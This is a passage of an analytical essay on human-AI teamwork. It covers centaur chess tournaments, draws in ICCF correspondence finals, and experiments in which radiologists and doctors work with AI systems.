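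Mission Control then came sixth of ten in the final. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) explains how a centaur called Flyingfatman beat it in the first round. The centaur steered into a sharp, deeply analysed opening, then played a newer move that was missing from Mission Control's opening book. The engine kept playing fast when it should have spent longer calculating. Three moves later the centaur made a quiet bishop move, which worked only because it could give up a rook for a knight six moves after that. The sacrifice was too far ahead for Mission Control's search to reach until the engine's position was already lost.

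Mission Control's one win, two losses and six draws do not establish that people had learned to exploit the machine's weaknesses. When 62% of games are drawn, chance alone easily moves a nine-game score by a point. Rajlich won for the second time, finishing two points ahead of Mission Control. Dennis Breder tied with two other entries for second place, half a point behind Rajlich, but played only two of his nine games as a centaur and left the rest to his engine. Nickel credits Breder's result to a strong opening book and an opponent who ran out of time in a drawish position.

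Opening books and technical problems could also matter more than computing power. The owner of Mission Control had played in the March final under another name, using his big machine, and finished last. He blamed endgame bugs, lost connections and a bad move from his opening book, and he credited his later success partly to a better book.

Anson Williams, a London engineer with no chess rating, won the seventh event in 2007. Uwe Märtens came second in the eighth in 2008. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) answers "yes, but" to the question of whether centaurs had been better than engines. Centaurs had better results overall, and their advantage was clearer in round-robin events where players could prepare. But engines drew many games, especially with the white pieces, and won a few spectacular ones.

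### Judging the moves instead of the results

Tournament scores depend on a few decisive games, so it helps to look at the quality of every move. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used the engine Stockfish 4, released in August 2013, to evaluate moves. He analysed 4,374 performances, each usually consisting of one entrant's games in one event. He split long matches between engines into ten-game pieces to make them comparable. The set included 850 performances from all eight PAL/CSS tournaments.

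Regan measured how often a player chose the move that Stockfish ranked first. He also measured average error, which is how much worse Stockfish rated the player's moves than its own top choices. He calculated the error both in raw form and scaled to allow for positions in which one side was already ahead.

Regan then compared the 850 freestyle performances with almost the same number of engine performances from the same years. Freestyle players took 8 of the top 10 places for matching moves, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. They did slightly worse than the engines on average error, mainly because of one set of engine matches run by a group called CEGT. The engines in those matches had two hours for the first 40 moves, while freestyle players had an hour or an hour and a half for the whole game, plus a few seconds per move. When Regan added engine games from the next five years, freestyle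 players still led in matching and were nearly level with the engines on error.

Together, the two results imply that centaurs lost more, on average, when they differed from Stockfish. Average error is the share of moves that differ from Stockfish's choice multiplied by the average loss on those moves, so a group that differs less often but has the same average error must lose more each time. Human overrides may have been rare but led to large errors. Centaurs may also have often chosen moves on which several engines agreed, which would raise their match with any other engine without making them play better. A leaderboard can't distinguish between these explanations, because a move that differs from Stockfish 4 isn't necessarily one on which a person overrode their own engine.

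Regan notes that his judge rarely took more than 20 seconds over a move, far less than many of the players did. He defends this by comparing it to a net, which can show which of two ponds has more particles even if most of them slip through. An earlier version of the study used Rybka 3 as the judge, which may have favoured the many freestyle teams that had used older versions of Rybka, so he started again with Stockfish. He also notes that the comparison with later engines is biased against the freestyle teams, because those engines had up to five more years of development.

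### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

InfinityChess invited 30 players to a tournament in which everyone met everyone, from February to April 2014. Each side had 90 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. Before every round, players could choose whether to enter their moves by hand, as centaurs, or let an engine play automatically. Nickel, who directed the event, published a count after 18 of the 29 rounds. It covers the 96 games in which a centaur met an engine playing alone:

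| Centaurs' games | Played | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 55.7% |
| With White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 64.8% |
| With Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44.0% |
| Against Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56.3% |
| Against Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50.0% |
| Against Houdini | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69.2% |
| Against Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50.0% |

The centaurs' score of 55.7% corresponds to a lead of about 40 rating points. It is 1.8 standard errors above an even score. If the two sides were equally strong, a gap this large in either direction would occur in about one such sample in fifteen. The centaurs also had White more often, which is an advantage because White moves first. Weighting both colours equally lowers their score to 54.4%, which is a lead of about 31 rating points and 1.5 standard errors above even.

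Nickel noticed that 20 of the centaurs' 24 wins came with White, and concluded that their advantage lay mainly in exploiting the opening. The numbers don't establish that. When a centaur has White, the engine has Black, so the same 54 games can be described as centaurs attacking well or engines defending badly. Centaurs scored 8.8 percentage points more with White than the engines did with White, which means they also scored 8.8 points more with Black than the engines did with Black. Nickel may still be right about openings, which were important in earlier events too, but showing this would require an analysis of the games.

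The results against Cryptic, a private engine, matter more. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran it on machines with 16 or 20 processor cores, while most centaurs had a couple of PCs with four or six cores each. Cryptic scored 50% against the centaurs. Without those 30 games, the centaurs' score rises to 58.3%, so part of their lead may have come from meeting engines on modest hardware. Centaurs sometimes had more than one computer as well, and connecting four machines gives an advantage that an engine could use without a human.

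Entrants were also not randomly assigned to play as centaurs or engines. Sixteen always played as centaurs, nine did so unless they had other obligations, three usually entered engines but occasionally played as centaurs, and only two always entered engines. Some engines thus played alone because their owners were busy. These engines ran on their owners' usual computers, which makes for a fair comparison, but they may have lacked opening books prepared for their specific opponents.

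Williams won the tournament with 20.5 out of 29, a point ahead of Alvin Alcala of the Philippines, according to The Week in Chess's *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). The final standings list players but not their modes of play, so centaurs and engines can be compared only up to round 18. Williams had also finished second, third and first in PAL/CSS finals in 2007. These results are good evidence that some people are much better than others at running a centaur, but weaker evidence that a centaur beats an engine, since most of his opponents were centaurs too.

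### What people added and what they cost

Nickel's account of what people contributed in 2014 covers much of Cowen's list from the year before. He adds that they chose between moves an engine rated as equal and could steer towards positions that a known opponent's engine played badly. A team could divide this work, though coordinating it took time.

People were also slower than engines playing alone, which lose no time on operating the software. An engine gains seconds with each book move, so it leaves the opening with more time on its clock than it started with. It also thinks throughout the opponent's turn and can often reply at once. Nickel adds that engines are sometimes more objective because nobody interrupts them, and that they then find key moves that centaurs underestimate or overlook.

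One game from the ninth round shows how hard it was to supply help at the right moment. Erdogan Günes, a centaur playing Black, could exchange queens into a level endgame or give check with his queen and keep attacking. Several engines rated both options about equal. Günes trusted them, took the endgame and drew, but the check would have won. After the natural replies, White's knight threatens a rook in the corner. Black has to let the knight take the rook and instead push a pawn to one square short of promotion. The sacrifice succeeds about ten moves later, when White cannot stop two advanced pawns.

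In tests after the game on one four-core computer, Stockfish took three minutes to rank the check first, Rybka five, Komodo seven, Fritz eleven and Houdini 80. But when somebody entered the check and the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish needed only about half a minute to show that Black was probably winning. A person could have steered the engine in this way, as Cowen had described, but Günes didn't. His opponent, William Fuller, knew about the danger because his copy of Komodo had pointed out the check during the three and a half minutes Günes spent thinking. Günes could therefore have learned of the danger by running a second engine and waiting a little longer.

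In *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (2014), Juan Molina, who finished sixth, lists fifteen games, out of the tournament's 435, that accidents decided or distorted. Seven contained mouse slips or wrongly entered moves. One player, meaning to capture with his queen, dropped it on the adjacent square and lost a game he should have drawn. In another game, a wrongly entered queen move allowed immediate checkmate. One player left the board while in a slightly worse position, and another twice resigned unnecessarily, once because he was short of time and wrongly thought he had blundered. A player also lost an endgame that was a known draw.

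Engines had accidents too. Molina blames bugs for two of the fifteen games, and in a third Stockfish made a terrible pawn move that nobody could reproduce. But about half of the errors on the list happened only because a person was entering the moves. A mouse slip is an unintentional false override. If a game lasts about 50 moves a side, seven slips in 435 games is one in roughly 6,000 moves. Even that rate matters when opponents make hardly any other mistakes. When Molina excluded these games from his calculation of how well people had played, the large gap between the top two players and the third disappeared.

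### The Ultimate Challenge of 2017

At InfinityChess's next big event, which had a $20,000 prize fund, 89% of games were drawn, up from about 67% in the first 18 rounds in 2014. This change alone made an advantage much harder to detect. A side that draws 89% of its games and wins all the rest scores only 55.5%, slightly less than the centaurs scored against engines in 2014.

After 20 rounds, two entries not marked as centaurs, Zor and Soloman, led with 11.5 points each, and several centaurs were half a point behind, according to a table that Molina, posting as Ozymandias, published in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. Soloman finished tied for first on points, as Ozymandias noted in *$20,000 ICUC*, a forum thread about the event. The centaur Thomas_A_Anderson came third on a tie-break. The organisers had written during the event that Zor would probably keep the lead even if someone caught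 up, because it had met strong opponents and the tie-break rewarded that.

Molina complained that the tie-break rule had been changed to ignore each player's two weakest opponents. By his count after 12 rounds, Zor was the only leading player who had faced two opponents rated more than 200 points lower. The second of these opponents had followed the same losing line as the first up to move 26, despite having had four rounds to correct his opening book.

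Entries marked as centaurs in the table scored 209.5 points in 425 games, or 49.3%, including games against each other, so the engines scored slightly more than half. But two of the weakest regular entrants were centaurs, and without them the centaurs' share rises to 50.6%. Since leaving out two people changes which side is ahead, there is no sign of a real difference between the two ways of playing. The exact figures are also uncertain, because Molina adjusted some results to remove accidents and found several rounds in which the server's records gave the wrong mode of play.

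Comparing players with themselves is a better test, since many switched between centaur and engine-only play from round to round and presumably kept the same computers. Seven players had at least six games in each mode. Three performed better as centaurs and four with the engine alone. The engine alone did better by an average of 4 rating points, but with so few games chance could easily produce a difference of 20 points in either direction. Some of these players may have switched because they were doing badly, and some may have used different opening books in the two modes. Still, this comparison removes more of the differences in hardware and talent than the others do, and it shows no human contribution.

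Players disagreed about whether humans could still contribute anything. Patrik Schoupal had played on centaur teams since 2006 and was again among the leaders. In a later part of the *$20,000 ICUC* thread, he wrote that engines had become strong enough to draw on their own and that no person could suggest anything they had not already found. He thought he might stop playing. Molina thought that a centaur was still better than an engine, but that the difference was "negligible" and the choice had become a matter of style.

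Jef Kaan, a correspondence player, insisted that he did better as a centaur. He had his own opening analysis, which he couldn't load in engine mode, and he said that Stockfish still had positional flaws. At critical moments he compared other engines and picked an aggressive move that fitted his hunch. Molina examined the two games he believed were Kaan's wins and found that the opponent had come out of the opening badly in both. In one, the first four moves were already dubious. The wins are consistent with Kaan's account of his strengths, but good preparation against a poor opening book could equally explain them.

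Thomas Zipproth, who built a widely used opening book and played with an engine, had a similar explanation for the event as a whole. He wrote in the same thread that most wins came from errors in opening books or from games against a small group of weak players. He no longer found positions that calculation could not solve, apart from very closed ones and some endgames. Hardware had also lost some of its importance. Molina's PC, with a single slightly overclocked desktop processor, came close to the results of servers with many cores. Molina blamed the draws mainly on deep opening books combined with Stockfish.

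Thomas_A_Anderson still enjoyed the games of Schoupal and a few other centaurs because they contained good moves that were not an engine's first choice. Those moves may well have been as good as the engine's. They could be better only if the engine's choice was a mistake, and Nelson Hernandez, a former teammate of Williams, pointed out that this can rarely happen. If chess is a draw with correct play, a player can win only after the opponent makes a losing mistake. Against an opponent who makes almost none, a centaur's best idea leads to the same draw as the engine's routine move, while a mouse slip can still lose the game.

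## Correspondence chess and the limit of what results can show

Correspondence players can take days over one move, whereas freestyle players had an hour or two for a whole game. If people can still improve on engines anywhere in chess, it should be in correspondence play. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, and its standard time limit is 50 days for every ten moves. Its world championship began in 1950, long before useful engines, and still runs, so it is the longest continuous record of people playing with engines.

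The engines can also run for those extra days. Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world final, describes his working methods in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023). He had two servers that could evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second, and in one game he let them run for five days or more on every move. He also studied all of his opponents' earlier games before play began, and he advises anyone who wants to compete at this level to retire first.

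Unlike the freestyle events, the finals have no entries known to be engines playing alone. A finalist who simply copied an engine's moves would look like any other. Edwards thinks people who expect to draw with grandmasters by running Stockfish on a laptop are fantasising, and he invites them to prove it. The finals can't show whether he is right, because they compare centaurs only with one another.

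### The world finals

Before engines mattered, the best players won by wide margins. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship final in the 1960s with twelve more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field. But their games were far from perfect. When Edwards checked his own old games with modern engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them.

The share of games ending in draws rose from about three in four in ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*, which began in 2009, to nine in ten in its *World Championship 29 Final*, which began in 2015.

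| Final | Dates | Games finished | Draws | Decisive games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 136 | 101 (74%) | 35, three of them by default |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 136 | 123 (90%) | 13 |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 (88%) | 17, of which one player lost 13 |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 136 | 126 (93%) | 10, all because a player died |
| 34th | from December 2024 | 54% of 105 by August 2026 | all | none |

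Steffen Bock of Germany lost 13 games in the 32nd final. In the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a member ran a couple of those games through Stockfish and found the final positions even. Bock probably had problems away from the board. Of the 120 games that didn't involve him, 116 (97%) were draws.

Four players tied for first in that final with nine points out of 16. The tie-break added the scores of the opponents each had beaten, plus half the scores of those they had drawn with. Edwards had 68.25 and the others had 68. All four had beaten Bock and one other player, and the other player Edwards beat happened to finish half a point higher than the one each of his rivals beat.

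The 33rd final separated its players even less. Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion, died in December 2023 with ten of his games unfinished, and his opponents in those games received wins. Every other game was a draw. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records that those ten opponents shared the title. The other six had already drawn with Dronov, so they presumably missed a share of the title because their games with him ended before he died. Three players had already shared the 31st title, according to the list of champions kept by the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA).

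ICCF found only 15 qualified players willing to play in the 34th final, instead of the usual 17. By 23 August 2026, 54% of the games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!", as Tani (2026) wrote in the next *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. The unfinished games could still include a win, since quick draws tend to finish first.

### Edwards's case for the human player

Edwards argues that his winning ideas were human and that the engines only checked them. One of his examples is a game against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, explained in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). The game followed a well-known opening up to Black's 20th move. A 2014 book on the opening gave castling as White's only continuation, and the engines of the time also rated it best because it leaves White a pawn ahead.

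That pawn does not help White, however. Each side has a queen and one bishop, with White's bishop on the light squares and Black's on the dark squares. Black can therefore block White's pawns on dark squares, which White's bishop cannot attack. The engines counted the pawn but did not detect that White could make no progress.

Edwards instead offered to exchange a pair of rooks by moving his own to b5 (21.Rb5). This led to an ending in which each side kept a rook and a bishop. He had worked out that White would win it, but the win was too many moves away for the engines' search to reach. The players exchanged queens about ten moves later. White's king eventually crossed from the left edge of the board to the right to capture a pawn, and Black resigned after White's 77th move.

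This looks like the kind of correct override that centaur players hoped to make. The evidence is mostly Edwards's own account, though, and the win does not prove that the rook move was decisive, because Black had more than 50 moves afterwards in which to go wrong.

A 2017 win over Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, shows more clearly what Edwards contributed. He played a bishop move that engines rejected for days because it seemed to lose a knight. Four moves later, White can sacrifice the bishop next to Black's king and win. Edwards had written a book about that type of sacrifice, so he knew to look for it. When he entered the moves leading up to it, the engines evaluated the position as winning for White. This was the steering Cowen had described, and it was evidently valuable. But an engine that can confirm the idea from a position four moves later needs only a somewhat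 better search to find it unaided. Edwards also attributes the win partly to hardware, since Russian players had trouble getting powerful computers.

He thinks that neural-network engines have since removed most of this room. "Everything has changed", he writes, and people's main remaining hope may be to exploit small advantages through long manoeuvring behind fixed pawns. Judging by the crosstables, much of the change seems to have come earlier. The share of decisive games had already fallen from 26% to 10% by the final that ended in 2018, two years before Stockfish adopted a neural network.

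Edwards tried long manoeuvring in the 32nd final against Sergey Osipov of Russia. He wanted to force one of Black's pawns to advance step by step until White could break through on the other side of the board. His engines couldn't help with the plan because they repeatedly gave more than a dozen moves the same evaluation. Forcing the pawn to b5 took 37 moves. He believed he could force it further, but only by making more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have let Osipov claim a draw. He changed plans, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

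Edwards won two games in that final, against Miroslav Michalek and Bock. He says that one win came from a clerical error, so at most one can be credited to his ideas. If Bock made the error, Edwards may have outplayed Michalek. If Michalek made it, Edwards's other win was against Bock, who also lost to twelve other players. Edwards acknowledges that he was very lucky.

Edwards's conclusion is nearly the opposite of Kasparov's. He calls correspondence chess a canary in the coal mine and predicts that accountants, doctors, lawyers and others will find their professions under stress within a decade. Like Kasparov, he cites no measurements from outside chess.

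### What a draw can hide

A ceiling effect occurs when results come so close to the best possible score that they no longer show differences in skill. If every pupil in a class gets full marks, for example, the teacher can't tell which of them knows the most. In chess, if correct play leads to a draw, the ceiling against a near-perfect opponent is half a point, and a brilliant player and one who copies the engine both reach it.

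A real difference can be too small to see in one final. Suppose an engine alone would lose 2% of its games, and a person working with it could cut that to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a fair test would need about 2,300 games with the person and another 2,300 without. A finalist plays 16 games in two or three years, so 2,300 games would take her about 145 finals. The 33rd final was also less conclusive than it looks, because even if one game in 50 normally had a winner, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing none in 126 games.

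The run of draws has at least two possible explanations. The engines may draw by themselves, with the players adding nothing, or players on both sides may still correct an occasional engine mistake that would otherwise lose. The 2017 freestyle event favours the first explanation, because people who switched between centaur and engine-only play did about equally well in both, but they had far less time per move than correspondence players have. The finals show only that whatever the players add no longer changes who wins, so people may still sometimes find a better move.

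Edwards's game against Osipov could be an example of either. The moves his engines rated equal may all have led to the same draw, in which case his plan made no difference. Or his plan may have been better than anything the engines proposed, but still not enough to win against good defense. In both cases, he would have scored half a point.

Nobody has proved that correct play leads to a draw. *The future of chess* (2023), a note about that year's ICCF congress, lists as an open question whether perfect play would end in a draw or a win for one side. If White can force a win, all these draws contain mistakes that neither the players nor their engines detected. Play could then still improve, and some person or program might one day find out how.

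If a human partner contributes too little to affect results, there is little reason to pay for one unless the stakes are very high. Edwards spends many hours at the board and uses his servers for checking, but gains almost no points from it. Correspondence players put in this effort because they enjoy the game. The world championship preliminaries attracted 221 players in 2026, up from 180 the year before.

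### Attempts to bring back decisive games

ICCF's mildest remedy has been a new way to separate players who tie. Its usual tie-break counts wins first, which doesn't help when nobody has won a game. Lockwood (2025), in *ICCF Services Director's Report to Congress*, reports that organisers can now use the Prediction Criterion instead. The German federation's *Nachrichten vom Weltfernschachverband* (2025) lists its use in an open tournament that autumn. A tie-break can produce a single champion, but it doesn't reduce the number of draws. Lockwood's report also lists a proposal for handling the games of players who die, which had become a serious issue after the 33rd final.

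A second approach is to give some draws more credit than others. Nickel (2025) reports in *Not all draws are the same* that draws make up around 98% of games in many tournaments. He helped arrange a 78-game event on the ICCF server, starting in November 2025, to test a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar, a retired Slovenian physicist. A win is scored 5–0, a draw in which one side has more material left is scored 3–1, and a draw with equal material is scored 2–2. An ending with a rook against a knight, normally just a draw, would therefore be worth playing for. One reader objected that players would stop sacrificing material and that draws would rise to almost 100%.

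Changing the rules could also make people useful again, since ordinary engines are not built to aim for a favoured draw, but this advantage might not last if engines are adapted. Tom Gunn, a member of ICCF's Facebook group, compiled a list of proposals for reducing draws, including penalties for repeating a position. Jef Kaan, the centaur player from the 2017 freestyle event, reposted the list in 2022 as jefk, in *The 100 pct draw problem in ICCF (top) correspondence chess*, and noted that another forum member had already altered Stockfish's code to account for such a penalty. Larry Kaufman, who helped to develop the engine Komodo, favoured penalties for repetition and stalemate, but warned that even a tenfold increase in decisive games might leave them a tiny percentage of correspondence games.

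Players on a different server tried a more drastic rule that year. Black could not castle on the king's side, but a draw counted as a win for Black, so every game had a winner. Nigel Robson, who took part, found the games demanding and exciting but had too few results to say which side was better off. Kaufman said the rule had seemed almost perfectly balanced a few years before, but stronger engines now made White look better. Organisers may therefore have to adjust these rules as engines improve.

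ICCF has also held a world cup in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces and so makes most opening preparation useless. The winner of the final, which ended in June 2026, scored 7.5 out of 12. That is a larger share of the points than Edwards won, but players who ran out of time significantly distorted the results, according to ICCF's final report (2026), so the score is poor evidence that Chess960 solves the problem. Banning engines would probably produce more wins, but it would end the contest between centaurs. A separate rated division without engines did not get majority support in the rules committee, according to *Report of the Rules Director* (Doren, 2025).

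The most direct attempt to reduce draws is to start games from positions in which one side is already better. Engine tournaments have the same problem, and Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025) shows that the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) still used unbalanced openings in its 2025 final. Tansel Turgut, one of the ten joint world champions, and Gareth Yeo of Wales suggested that correspondence players try this too. In *Exciting New ICCF & TCEC Collaboration*, Bokar (2025) announced an unrated trial and hoped that the format might eventually count towards titles.

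The trial began in September 2025 with two groups of seven players. ICCF's *Unbalanced Openings Test Tournament 1 Section B* (2025) lists all 42 games in one group as still in progress, so there are no results yet to judge. In the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (Jouni, 2025), one participant, Harvey Williamson, wrote that he was already pleased to be in a tournament "where 99% of the games will not be draws".

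Even if he is right, it may still be impossible to separate the players by their results. In TCEC, two engines play each opening twice, once from each side. If an opening is so one-sided that the better side always wins, each engine wins once and they tie. An opening helps to separate two players only if it is close enough to the border between a win and a draw that one of them wins with the better side and the other doesn't.

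## Experiments that compare people, AI and the two together

Outside chess, people and AI systems often still make enough mistakes for an experiment to measure what each adds to the other. The usual experiment compares the scores of people working alone, the AI working alone, and people who see the AI's answer before giving their own. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

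The experiments scored different things, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common measure called Hedges' g. It is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (roughly, how far scores typically lie from the average), with a slight correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that one average is 2.3 points lower than the other.

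On average, teams did worse than the better of the two partners (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) but better than people alone (g = 0.64, 0.53 to 0.74). The AI therefore augmented people, but on average there was no synergy. Comparing teams with the better partner is slightly unfair to teams when the partners are about equally good, because the higher of two noisy averages tends to be inflated by chance. It also assumes that an organisation would know in advance which partner to choose.

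The average combines opposite results. Teams of people and AI outperformed both working alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe two experiments in which the AI was right 73% of the time. People who judged whether hotel reviews were fake scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following the AI. People who identified birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which means they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust themselves. The people judging hotel reviews may also have had little to add, since 55% on a yes-or-no question is barely better than guessing.

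These results are for older systems, since the collection period ended only about seven months after ChatGPT's public release. About 85% of them came from tasks with a fixed set of options. If teams still do worse than the AI on tasks where the AI beats people, synergy becomes rarer as AI improves, because the AI beats people on more tasks. Open-ended tasks such as writing may be an exception. Teams gained there on average (g = 0.19), but that estimate is based on only 34 results, and its confidence interval (−0.09 to 0.48) includes zero.

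### Whether people could learn to do better

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to find out when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis. In the typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never learned the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions that gave participants this feedback.

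Teams with feedback scored slightly above the better partner (g = 0.12), and teams without it scored below (g = −0.17). This difference was uncertain, but it was larger where the AI also explained its answers, with scores of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. An explanation may help only if people can check whether it tends to accompany right answers. But the figure of 0.30 rests on 24 results, and no study randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do.

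In three studies with data for each case, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. This narrows the gap between the team and the AI alone, but the team can't outperform the AI unless people also learn where it fails.

It can be hard to tell why people override an AI less over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who read over 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have had less time to disagree, since each radiologist's monthly number of scans nearly doubled. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but mortality is too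 coarse a measure to show which explanation is right.

### Why a better AI did not help radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how skilled people misuse good advice. In its experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI was trained on 224,316 X-rays but had no access to patients' clinical histories. Radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's history, or with both. They estimated the probability of each abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

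The experiment had three versions, each covering a weakness of the others:

- 159 radiologists read 15 patients in each condition and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repetitions so that they would forget their earlier answers.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

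Many of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. A radiologist could therefore score lower for seeing something the specialists missed. The main results held under several other ways of defining the right answer.

The AI did better than 78% of the radiologists. Its score of 0.85 means that for a randomly chosen patient with an abnormality and another without it, there is an 85% chance that the AI gives the first a higher probability of having it. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with the radiologist's unaided estimate scored 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information missing from the AI's predictions.

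Yet seeing the AI's predictions did not make them more accurate on average, even though it reduced the average distance between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%. Seeing the patient's history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's predictions made them more accurate when the predicted probability of an abnormality was very low, and less accurate when it was in the middle of the range.

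Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how radiologists change their minds:

log(odds with AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The odds are the probability that the abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is if the abnormality is present than if it is absent. Someone who correctly combined their own reading with the AI's prediction, counting only what the prediction added, would have b = d = 1. In the model that fitted best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight.

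Suppose a radiologist thinks an abnormality is 20% likely, and the AI's prediction is independent evidence that should multiply the odds by 16. Her odds should rise from 1:4 to 4:1, which is a probability of 80%. With the estimated weights, her probability rises only to 38%.

The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's assessment as independent of their own. Both were based on the same X-ray, so much of the AI's evidence was already reflected in the radiologists' opinions, and they counted it twice. Amin and colleagues built this double counting into their model. The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight, but that mistake cannot explain the harm, because adjusting an opinion too little in the right direction still improves it.

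Treating the AI's prediction as separate evidence can even move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose an abnormality affects one patient in ten, and a shadow makes the radiologist 60% sure of it. The AI usually gives 70% for shadows like this, but this time it gives 40%. Because that is lower than usual, she should lower her estimate. But 40% is well above one in ten, so she will raise her estimate if she treats the prediction as separate evidence. The radiologists did tend to raise their probabilities when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, although using it correctly would have lowered them on average.

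The researchers estimate that treating the AI as independent pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in about 23% of readings, where access to the AI increased their error by 4.2 percentage points. In another 25%, it pointed them in the right direction without going too far, and their error fell by 9.5 points. In the rest, they risked going too far, and their error rose by 3.2 points. These effects nearly cancel out, so the average shows no benefit.

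Agarwal and colleagues then looked for the best way to divide the work. They used the AI's prediction for each X-ray to assign the case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the prediction. They set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the best division left almost every case to the AI when a miss cost less than $100. When a miss cost so much that the radiologist's time hardly mattered, radiologists took part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI decided the other 49% alone because it did better without them.

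*Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a report of a 2026 meeting, describes a similar proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experimenters. The AI would read the cases it is confident about. Clinicians would read the rest and see the AI's answer only when they were unsure.

This division depends on the radiologists' current habits. If they combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether training could teach radiologists to do this. The researchers also considered one abnormality at a time. In practice, a radiologist may have to look at the same X-ray for other reasons, in which case handing one question to the AI saves little time.

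### Doctors with language models

The radiologists received only probabilities from the AI. A language model can discuss a case and answer questions, which might make its advice easier to use, but doctors gained little from one in the first well-known trial.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour for up to six written cases in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders, who didn't know which group an answer came from, gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, well above the doctors who used it.

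Part of that gap may come from the test. Empty boxes earned no points, and the doctors had limited time, while a language model can fill in every box within seconds. The researchers had also refined their prompt beforehand. Goh and colleagues suggest that doctors trained in prompting might do better. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial tested none of the proposed explanations, including the idea that doctors dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

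*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) used much harder cases, 302 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Twenty clinicians listed possible diagnoses unaided, then revised their lists using either search tools alone or search tools plus AMIE, a Google model built for diagnosis. The right diagnosis was in the top ten in 34% of the unaided lists, 44% of those revised with search alone, 52% of those revised with search and AMIE, and 59% of AMIE's own lists. AMIE alone again did better than the clinicians who used it, even though they could see images and tables from the reports and it had only the text.

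AMIE helped clinicians mostly by adding to their lists of possible diagnoses. They put the right diagnosis first in 25% of cases after using it, barely more than the 24% after ordinary search. They typically asked it only two questions per case. In a set of 56 cases that did not overlap with its training data, AMIE's lead over its users was smaller, 55% to 52%, and the set is too small to show whether that lead is real.

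The next trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, changed how doctors and the model worked together. It used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues, with 70 doctors. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the doctor, then write a comparison that listed agreements and disagreements and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors who answered first scored 75% with their usual resources and 82% after seeing the model's analysis. Another group saw the model's analysis before answering and scored 85%. The model alone averaged 87%, but its lead was small enough to be chance.

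| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone | Did the model alone beat doctors with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, overall score | 74% | 76% | 92% | Yes |
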